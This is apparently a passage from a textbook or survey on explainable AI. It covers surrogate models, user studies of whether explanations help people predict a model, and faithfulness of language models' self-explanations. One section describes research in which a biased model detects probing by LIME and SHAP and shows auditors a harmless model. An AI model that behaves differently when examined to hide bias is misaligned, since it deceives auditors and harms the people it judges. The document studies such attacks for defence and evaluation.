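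Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, developed a way to generate misleading explanations of this kind and showed in a user study that they could lead domain experts to trust a black box they should not have trusted. The explanations could mislead despite high fidelity, because a surrogate can match a biased model's outputs without revealing the bias. Suppose the lender's model refused everyone under 30, and most applicants under 30 had been in their jobs for less than two years. The rule about time in the job would then match most of the model's outputs, but nobody reading it would learn that age mattered. This is the reverse of Rudin's example, in which the surrogate uses race and the model does not.

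### Models that detect the explanation software

A company can also leave the explanation software alone and tamper with the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this to mislead LIME and SHAP, a similar method that estimates Shapley values. Both methods feed the model altered copies of a case, which often look unlike real cases. For example, LIME may add random noise to each value, so that a yes-or-no field coded as 0 or 1 becomes 0.4.

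Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered copies from real cases, and used it to build a disguised model e:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

A biased model f makes the decisions about real people, while the explanation software mostly receives the outputs of a harmless model ψ.

The researchers tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers, holding back a tenth of each set for testing. The biased model f used only race for the first two data sets and only gender for the borrowers, so an accurate explanation should have named race or gender as the main factor. The harmless model used one other feature. The table shows how often the disguise removed race or gender from first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model made the same decision as the biased one.

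| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME disguise | Same decisions, SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Borrowers | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, and hiding the bias from it did not change any of the model's decisions. In one explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 while the weight on an irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. Fooling SHAP required a model that decided 9 to 25 per cent of cases differently from the biased one, because the detector misclassified some real cases as altered copies. Hiding the bias from SHAP also worked less often when the harmless model used two features instead of one (67 per cent for defendants and 71 per cent for communities).

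An auditor who checked how well the surrogate matched the model on LIME's altered copies might find nothing wrong, since the surrogate could describe the harmless model accurately. But the auditor could catch these particular models by counting their real decisions. The biased model for defendants predicted reoffending for every African-American and for nobody else, and the version disguised to fool LIME made the same predictions about real defendants. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on an explanation alone to show that a model is fair.

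The attack also needs a good detector. When Slack and colleagues used detectors that could not separate altered copies from real cases, LIME and SHAP both identified race as the most important feature. The attack worked well against LIME once the detector's F1 score passed about 0.8. Generating more realistic copies should therefore make the attack harder. Using both methods also helps, since models disguised to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some disguised to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to foil the same attack.

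### The defence from idealisation

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that a model can be wrong and still help people understand something. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. The law is still roughly accurate in a wide range of conditions, and physicists know when it fails and have more accurate equations for those cases.

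The rationalization objection, as Fleisher calls it, is that surrogates offer only made-up reasons. The best version, he thinks, is that surrogates calculate their outputs differently from the black box and sometimes get its outputs wrong, and that anything with both faults probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that this makes them unhelpful, because the gas law has the same faults and is still helpful.

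He lists three ways idealisations help. They make a model simple enough to understand, mark some factors as unimportant, and draw attention to the pattern people care about. LIME does all three when it gives most features a weight of zero and shows the rest. In one case, LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The network did not calculate a weighted sum as LIME's linear model does, but its developers could still see that it would fail on pictures of huskies in snow.

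The three benefits do not guarantee a good surrogate. The rule on g is simple, treats time in the job as unimportant and draws attention to money, yet it misleads Ana. Fleisher says these features are only some evidence of a successful idealisation, and the model must also predict well. He concedes that explanation methods disagree with one another and are vulnerable to attacks like the one on LIME and SHAP, so successful uses may be rare at present. The attack also shows a limit of his comparison with gases, because the system in the attack is built to behave differently when it is examined, so that its bias stays hidden, and a gas is not.

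Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a helpful idealisation from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model's designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the designers later removed the assumption. Sullivan applies a view associated with the philosopher Michael Strevens, that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules, which hardly change the answer at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan finds that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail this kind of test, and suggests ways to improve them.

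We can run the same check on the two-split loan tree by adding back the third split. The tree still predicts that a second year would be enough for Ana. However, the two-split tree predicted that no amount of money would be enough, whereas with the third split a g of 40 is sufficient. Omitting the split is therefore a serious problem only for her question about money.

Páez also defends simple surrogates but doubts that they are idealisations in the usual senses. Scientists hope to remove some idealisations as their computers and mathematics improve, but restoring all the detail to a surrogate would recreate the black box. Other idealisations, such as those Strevens describes, keep only the true causes that matter. There should be one such set of causes, but many surrogates can match a black box equally well. Páez instead judges a surrogate by whether it lets people answer what-if questions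 correctly. He requires it to approximate the black box reasonably well and to have passed tests with users.

But a surrogate could meet both requirements and still fail by his own standard. The tree with a cut-off of 36 is easy to understand and matches the black box on all ten applicants, but someone who used it to work out what Ana needed would get the wrong answer. Anyone testing such a surrogate has to compare people's what-if answers with the black box's outputs, because people may understand the surrogate perfectly and repeat its mistakes.

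The comparison with physics can also make a surrogate seem to explain more than it does. The gas law describes gases, whereas a surrogate describes another model. Even a perfect surrogate for the lender's model would not show that people with short job histories are worse at repaying loans. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists often make this kind of inference when they explain a reliable model and treat the explanation as insight into the phenomenon the model was trained on. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing from biomedical examples that imperfect explanations can suggest new hypotheses and contribute to justified scientific understanding. Both papers could be right about the lender. A surrogate might suggest that job length affects repayment,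 but the lender would need repayment records to test the idea.

### Which errors matter to the user?

The defence works only if the surrogate's errors do not affect the answer to the question someone is asking. The following table compares the loan surrogates on four questions.

| Would the model approve... | Lender's model | g ≥ 30 | t ≥ 2 | t ≥ 2 and g ≥ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with a second year in the job? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
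| Ana with a g of 30? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ana with a g of 40? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G with a second year in the job? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each one-rule surrogate gets two answers right, and the two-split tree gets three. The tree errs only by refusing people the model would approve, so any change that gets Ana approved by the tree will also get her approved by the model. She can safely act on that advice, though she may do more than she needs to, such as waiting a year when she could have paid off 15 thousand of debt. A lender using the tree to estimate how many loans it will make could get too low a number, which could be costly.

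It also helps to know where a surrogate stops working. The rule about time in the job is exact for anyone with a g of at least 20 but below 40, which includes Ana. If the broker told her this range, she would know not to use the rule to predict what would happen at a g of 40. Without the range, she might conclude that money never matters. Räz warns that a simplified explanation can mislead people who are not told how it differs from the full one, but that telling them everything can overload them. An expert could instead explain only the differences that matter for a particular person's aims, although this takes much more work than sending everyone the same summary.

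We know the limits of the rule on g because we know the rules of the lender's model, but the broker has to estimate those limits by testing. A broker with access to the model could run it on Ana's application with a g of 30 before advising her to find another 5 thousand. A broker who sees only past decisions could look for clients with a g in the thirties and less than two years in the job. If there are none, the broker has no evidence that the rule on g holds for someone in Ana's position, even if its fidelity is high for everyone else.

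## How is it measured whether an explanation helps someone predict a system?

A surrogate can match the lender's model closely and still be useless to a broker who misreads it. Fidelity compares only the outputs of the two models, so it doesn't measure whether the broker understands the surrogate. Researchers therefore test directly how well people can predict the model's outputs.

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. For example, they might read explanations of the lender's decisions about applicants A to H, then predict what the model will decide about applicant I. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after an edit to that input. For example, they might see that the model refused Ana, then predict whether it would approve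 her if her g were 30.

Both tests use the same measure of success:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 60 per cent of the outputs correctly without an explanation and 72 per cent with one, the gain is 12 percentage points. A confusing explanation can make predictions less accurate, so that the gain is negative.

### Four controls

A gain in prediction accuracy means little if people can get the answers right in some other way. Hase and Bansal combined four controls to prevent this, and they say no earlier study had done so.

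- **Separate test items.** An explanation of Ana's refusal reveals that the model refused her, so asking what the model did with her would only test reading. Hase and Bansal cite three earlier studies that explained and tested the same cases.
- **A baseline with unexplained examples.** Someone who has seen what the model did with ten applicants can often guess what it will do with the eleventh. The baseline must therefore include the same examples and outputs, without the explanations.
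- **A balance of right and wrong outputs.** Suppose the lender's model is right about repayment for 90 per cent of applicants. A participant who is good at judging who will repay could match its outputs about 90 per cent of the time while knowing nothing about the model. If the model is wrong in half the test cases, this strategy scores only 50 per cent.
- **Forced answers.** An anchor may apply to hardly anyone. If people could skip questions, they might answer only where the anchor applies and score nearly 100 per cent, although it tells them nothing about everyone else.

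Balancing the cases makes the test fairer but less like ordinary use. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the model is wrong and not at all when it is right. The gain would be 10 points on a balanced test, where the model is wrong in half the cases, but only 2 points if the model were wrong for 10 per cent of applicants.

### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

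Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some of the students came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One neural network predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Another used a table of census data to predict whether people earned over 50,000 dollars.

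Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a decision-boundary method, a prototype method, or a composite of the other four. The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that eventually changed the output, much like a counterfactual explanation. The prototype method used a network built to classify an input by its similarity to stored examples, and showed the student the most similar one.

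In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw up to 32 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its output for an edited version of each. They then did this again with explanations of the original outputs. Half of the edits changed the model's output.

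The table shows the gains in percentage points. Each response counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchors | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
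| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

Only two of the 20 gains were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Neither is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025. Even if we count only the five comparisons on tabular data, the threshold is 0.01, slightly below LIME's p-value. If all the explanations were useless and the 20 comparisons were independent, at least two would look significant about one time in four. That figure is rough because the comparisons overlap, but the two results are better treated as tentative.

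The experiment does not show that the explanations were useless either, because so few people took part that the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent interval for anchors on tabular data, for example, runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. Hase and Bansal aimed for at least three complete tests for each combination of explanation and data, and gave most of the remaining places to the composite method.

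Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because everyone made the predictions first without explanations and then again after seeing explanations, and no group repeated them without explanations. In the forward test, the average gain across the five methods was close to zero, so practice probably mattered little there. In the counterfactual test, all five gains were positive and averaged 6 points, some of which could come from seeing the same questions twice.

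One of the test sentences shows how an explanation can fail. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the output became negative. LIME had given all three of the original words tiny weights, so its explanation gave people no reason to expect that changing them would matter. According to the anchor, "bittersweet" was enough for a positive output, but this doesn't help predict the output for a sentence without that word. After people had seen an explanation, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

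Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME and the composite method had the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, although the composite method did not clearly improve prediction accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly predicted better. For text, each extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest link is still possible. A designer who relies only on people's ratings could therefore choose an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model.

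### Predicting a model and deciding with it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured prediction and decisions together in a much larger set of experiments. They recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom.

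The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw the amounts it added for each feature or did not. They arranged for the two- and eight-feature models to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the test. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

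As expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, but those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model guessed least accurately. In the first experiment, the average guessing errors of the best and worst groups differed by up to $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, the people who could predict the model best did not follow it significantly more closely than those who saw a black box with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were. Their own price estimates were also hardly more accurate. Between any two groups that had a model, the average error differed by at most about 16,000 dollars, or 1 per cent of the average price.

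Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model valued an invented apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, at 1.5 million dollars, which was too high. People who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this figure than people who could not, and the average estimate with the visible two-feature model was 1.48 million dollars. The result was the same in the second experiment, where prices were scaled down to typical American levels.

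The third experiment did not find that people who saw the model's workings corrected it less. People in that experiment estimated all the prices before they saw the model, so they may already have noticed the odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed figures had distracted people from the apartment's strange layout, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored people to that prediction. In the fourth experiment, they removed the guessing step and warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the model's workings again corrected it less if they had not been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had. This supports the idea that the display distracted people, and suggests a simple remedy, which is to warn people when software can recognise an unusual case.

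These participants were members of the public using simple models, and experts might use the same information better. The results are still good evidence that people can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, because the researchers measured both in the same people.

### How detailed should a surrogate be?

*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, by Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), tested how much detail people need in a surrogate. The researchers told 57 psychology students that an AI could identify a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements, such as its alcohol and colour. The students tried to match the AI's performance on the same task. Some had a surrogate decision tree with one, two or three levels of splits, and a control group had no tree. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without.

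Students with a tree were much more accurate than the control group, but accuracy was about the same for all three depths. The deepest tree took students roughly three times as long to use as the shallowest, but it also led them to trust the AI more and feel they understood it better. Students generally trusted the AI less with the two simpler trees than with no tree. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that an explanation can be too simple.

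The AI was supposedly almost always right, so a student who learned to classify wine would also predict the AI correctly, and the test could not distinguish the two skills. The tree also stayed on the screen during the main test, so students could follow its branches to an answer without remembering or understanding anything. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the tree for a final round. The experiment therefore shows that students can apply a small tree, and that extra levels made them more trusting but not noticeably more accurate.

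### What people assume before they see an explanation

People usually start with some idea of what a system will do. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people first assume an AI will decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer. For example, if the explanation resembles the one they would give for "quill", they become more confident that the AI said "quill".

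The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule. For an image x, an explanation e and a possible answer c,

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp( −λ (1 − sim) )

P(c | x) is how likely people think answer c is before they see the explanation, and sim is the similarity between the explanation and the one they would give for c. λ controls how quickly the probability they give c falls as the similarity falls.

Suppose people looking at a picture think there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI labelled it "toaster" and a 30 per cent chance that it labelled it "quill". The explanation is a saliency map whose highlighted parts have a similarity of 0.2 to the parts people would highlight for "toaster" and 0.8 to the parts they would highlight for "quill". If λ is 3, the map supports "quill" about six times as strongly as "toaster", and the probability of "quill" rises from 30 to 72 per cent.

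Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of people guessed which of two labels the AI had given each picture without seeing an explanation, and another group guessed with the help of a saliency map. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label. Across the pictures, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with the answers of the group that saw the maps (0.86, where 1 would mean that the predictions and answers ranked the pictures identically).

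This theory explains why the AI's accuracy in a test matters. One of the two labels was always correct, so someone who assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted its answer for only 34 per cent of these pictures. With a more accurate AI, the same assumption would usually be correct, and an explanation could do little to improve people's predictions. The theory also implies that a map can mislead people if it resembles their own reasons for the wrong answer, even if it accurately shows what influenced the AI.

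### Trained programs in place of people

User studies are slow and expensive, so most can compare only a few explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called SimEvals for screening explanations with a program before running a user study. Researchers train a machine-learning model on examples of what a participant would see, each paired with the correct answer, then test it on other examples. If the model does better with one kind of explanation than with another, that explanation contains more usable information for the task.

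Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation. In the second, participants predicted whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data had a fault, in which some people's missing ages had been filled in with the average age. The researchers ran their own studies of the second and third tasks with 80 people each, 20 per kind of explanation. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results.

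The table compares programs with people. The explanations include SHAP's Shapley values and a GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Task | Explanation | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
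| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detecting faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When one explanation helped the program far more than another, it generally helped people more too. The best explanation depended on the task. LIME was best for predicting the effect of raising a feature, probably because its weights show which way the output moves. A Shapley value compares a person's actual value for the feature with other people's. For example, Ana's attribution for time in the job was −0.4, even though more time would help her. SHAP and GAM were much better than LIME for detecting faulty data.

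The forward-simulation comparison is weaker than it looks because the people and the program did different tasks. The program saw an explanation of the same case it had to predict, which violates the first of Hase and Bansal's controls. LIME's weights nearly add up to the model's output, so a program can calculate the answer from them. The human figures pool Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests, in which people did not have an explanation of the exact input they were predicting. The other two comparisons are fairer because the people and the programs saw the same kind of information.

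Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. If a program reaches 100 per cent accuracy, the explanation contains the answer, but people may not find it. Many participants given LIME explanations learned to predict the effect of raising a feature's value, but others did not. Small differences in accuracy between programs may not appear in people's results at all.

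### Language models in place of people

A SimEvals program starts with no knowledge of loans or wine, so the researchers have to train a new one for each kind of explanation. A language model can use the same instructions and explanations as a person, without special training. But it also has prior knowledge, so when asked to predict the output of the lender's model, it might instead estimate who is likely to repay.

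Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this. They re-ran and extended ConSim, a test that Poché and other colleagues introduced in 2025. The simulators had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which did tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a short biography or the emotion in a message. The simulators were four language models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

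For each test, the researchers drew 40 texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. They used 20 as examples and 20 as test items. In one baseline, the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. In another, it also received the 20 examples with the classifier's outputs. Other versions added one of three kinds of explanation: concepts that the classifier associated with each class, attributions for individual words, or written reasons. The researchers repeated this for 50 random draws and compared each explanation with the matching baseline.

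The explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average accuracy was around 64 to 68 per cent with or without them. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. Word attributions significantly helped only Qwen, and written reasons did not reliably help any of the three. Llama, the weakest simulator, tended to do worse with explanations.

These small gains could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators did not use it. Several results suggest that the simulators were mostly solving the original classification task themselves:

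- On several data sets, simulators that saw only the class names matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time. Always giving the true answer would score 50 per cent, so they must also have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. They probably found the same texts confusing.
- Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged. Any two versions of the instructions led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time.
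- On a set of film reviews, simulators nearly always gave the true sentiment. They matched the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about what someone would score by ignoring it.
- Very different explanations could give the same score. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another said that words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" counted against it. On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 71.2 per cent with either method.

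Telling the simulators to copy the classifier even when they disagreed with it did not solve the problem and generally lowered their scores. The explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues describe these results as consistent with a shortcut, not as proof that the simulators ignored the explanations.

ConSim addressed this by hiding the class names, so the simulator had to answer "Class_0" or "Class_1". To score well, it had to work out which label meant "surgeon" as well as recognise a surgeon's biography. But an explanation can reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this by adding a trivial explanation that only named the class, in effect identifying Class_0 as "surgeon". This explanation contained no information about how the classifier works, yet the simulator scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher with it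 than with the best real method, and 13.8 points higher than with no explanation. When the class names were visible, the same trivial explanation added only 0.2 points.

These results make scores from language-model simulators hard to interpret on their own. A score of 70 per cent may reflect what the simulator already knows about the subject, so researchers need to report the same simulator's score without the explanation. When class names are hidden, even a large gain may come from the explanation revealing them. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. The best concept method beat each of the others in 60 to 66 per cent of matched tests, but by less than 2 points on average.

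Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, adding a trivial explanation like theirs as a check, and using several simulators on tasks they cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might use explanations better. They did not test people, so their results cast doubt on using models in place of human participants but do not show that people would take the same shortcut to the same extent.

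### What prediction leaves out

People, like surrogates, can match a system's outputs while relying on the wrong inputs. If all the lender's applicants with under two years in the job were under 30, and all the others were 30 or older, an explanation based on age could lead people to the same predictions as one based on time in the job. A forward test on those applicants could not distinguish the two explanations.

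A counterfactual test could show that the explanation about age is wrong if it changed Ana's age to 35 and nothing else. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the model to approve her, but it would still refuse.

A faithful explanation can also fail to help. The people who were shown exactly how the eight-feature apartment model worked were the worst at predicting its outputs. A low gain may therefore mean that an explanation is hard to use rather than false.

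A person can predict a system's outputs without knowing when to follow them. A loan officer who could predict every output of the lender's model would still not know which refusals were mistakes. To test whether an explanation helps the officer recognize mistakes, researchers have to compare the officer's decisions with whether borrowers repaid their loans.

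## Does a language model's explanation of itself help predict its behaviour?

A language model can produce a simplified predictor of itself in words. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its two rules with a language model, which refuses her and adds that applicants need two years in their current job. This is a self-explanation, a language model's statement of why it gave an output. A reader could infer that the model will also refuse applicant C and will probably approve B, much as if the lender had published the rule t ≥ 2. But unlike a surrogate, the statement was not fitted to the model's outputs, so it may not match them. Researchers therefore compare what readers infer from a self-explanation with what the model does on related inputs.

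### Generality and precision

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures. In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers yes for penguins. Precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers. Generality is the variety of the questions about which a reader can infer an answer:

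generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One way to calculate the similarity of two questions is to count the main words they share and divide by the number of different main words in the pair. Suppose we test "all birds can fly" by asking if sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly. Any two of these questions share one word, "fly", out of three, so their similarity is 1/3 and the generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model answers yes only for sparrows, the precision is 1/3. A narrower explanation, that eagles fly because they have strong wings, might support inferences only about bald eagles and golden eagles. Those questions share two words out of four, so the generality falls to 0.5. If the model answers yes to both, the precision is 100 per cent.

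Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge. Language models wrote related questions, and crowd workers used the tested model's explanations to infer how it would answer them. Precision, the share of inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers, was 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches were hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

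People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are old. The study also had no baseline without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

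### How much does a self-explanation add?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the gain over a baseline for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions of cases and answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Three of the seven data sets were medical, and the others covered staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

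Each model explained its answers. Five language models then acted as simulators and predicted its answer to a similar case, which outside the moral dilemmas was a real record that differed in at most two facts. The simulators always saw the original case and answer, but saw the explanation in only one of two attempts. The measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

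GPT-5.2's explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.5 to about 82 per cent, which is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest gain and larger Qwen models did better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

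These averages combine very different results across topics. The normalised gain was 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal.

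After reading the explanation, all five simulators were wrong in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the simulators may have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanation.

A model's explanations of itself can also help people predict its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same kind of general-knowledge questions as Chen and colleagues. They wrote seven follow-ups to each of 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered. Participants guessed GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, gave their confidence and wrote down their reasons, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations improved participants' accuracy, and the written reasons suggest that participants used the explanations. Evidence from people is valuable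 here because, as Poché and colleagues found, a language-model simulator can bypass an explanation and answer the question itself.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as simulators, with explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The explanations raised average accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger. These gains are much larger than those in Mayne and colleagues' study, but the simulators could decline to guess when they thought the answer could not be inferred. Declining probably counted as a wrong answer, because on one type of follow-up the weaker simulator scored only 41 per cent without an explanation, which is worse than chance. The explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making the simulators more willing to guess.

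### Reasoning, summaries and attributions

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or explain its answer afterwards. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found a clear difference between the two on the general-knowledge questions.

A second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found a large effect. It used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. GPT-5 mini predicted how each of three small models would answer the second question, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

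The paper also compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Software found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the model's answer and inserted it into a fixed statement of what the model relied on. In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution in more fluent English. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
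|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution in fluent English | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A single quoted sentence was more useful than the model's own after-the-fact explanation, so self-explanations are not always the better choice. Fluent wording alone did not make an attribution useful.

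The reasoning may have helped partly because it contained facts from the passage. One follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing the model's earlier reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader could have found that fact in the passage without knowing anything particular about the model.

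Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with the Qwen 3 models. Explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, helped simulators more than the models' raw reasoning, which averaged 722 words. The researchers suggest that simulators had more trouble finding the relevant part of a long text. Which form helps more therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much text the simulator has to read.

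A model can also explain itself by writing a counterfactual, an edited input that it claims would change its decision. Running the model on the edited input shows whether the claim is true. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at writing these counterfactuals. Prompts that guided the models with rationales led to smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people thought important, but these edits changed the models' decisions less reliably. Such prompting can therefore make an explanation more convincing but less faithful.

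### Unusual behaviour and training

A patient's record has a limited number of facts, so a model's explanation can mention most of the important ones, but this is harder for a long conversation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in long conversations, most of them between real users and a chatbot. The study's software, CHIVE, ran a model 30 times on each prompt. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged surprising behaviour, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt and running the model again.

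Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code had a function with two inputs called "max" and "min", and Gemma treated "max" as the largest number the function could return. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

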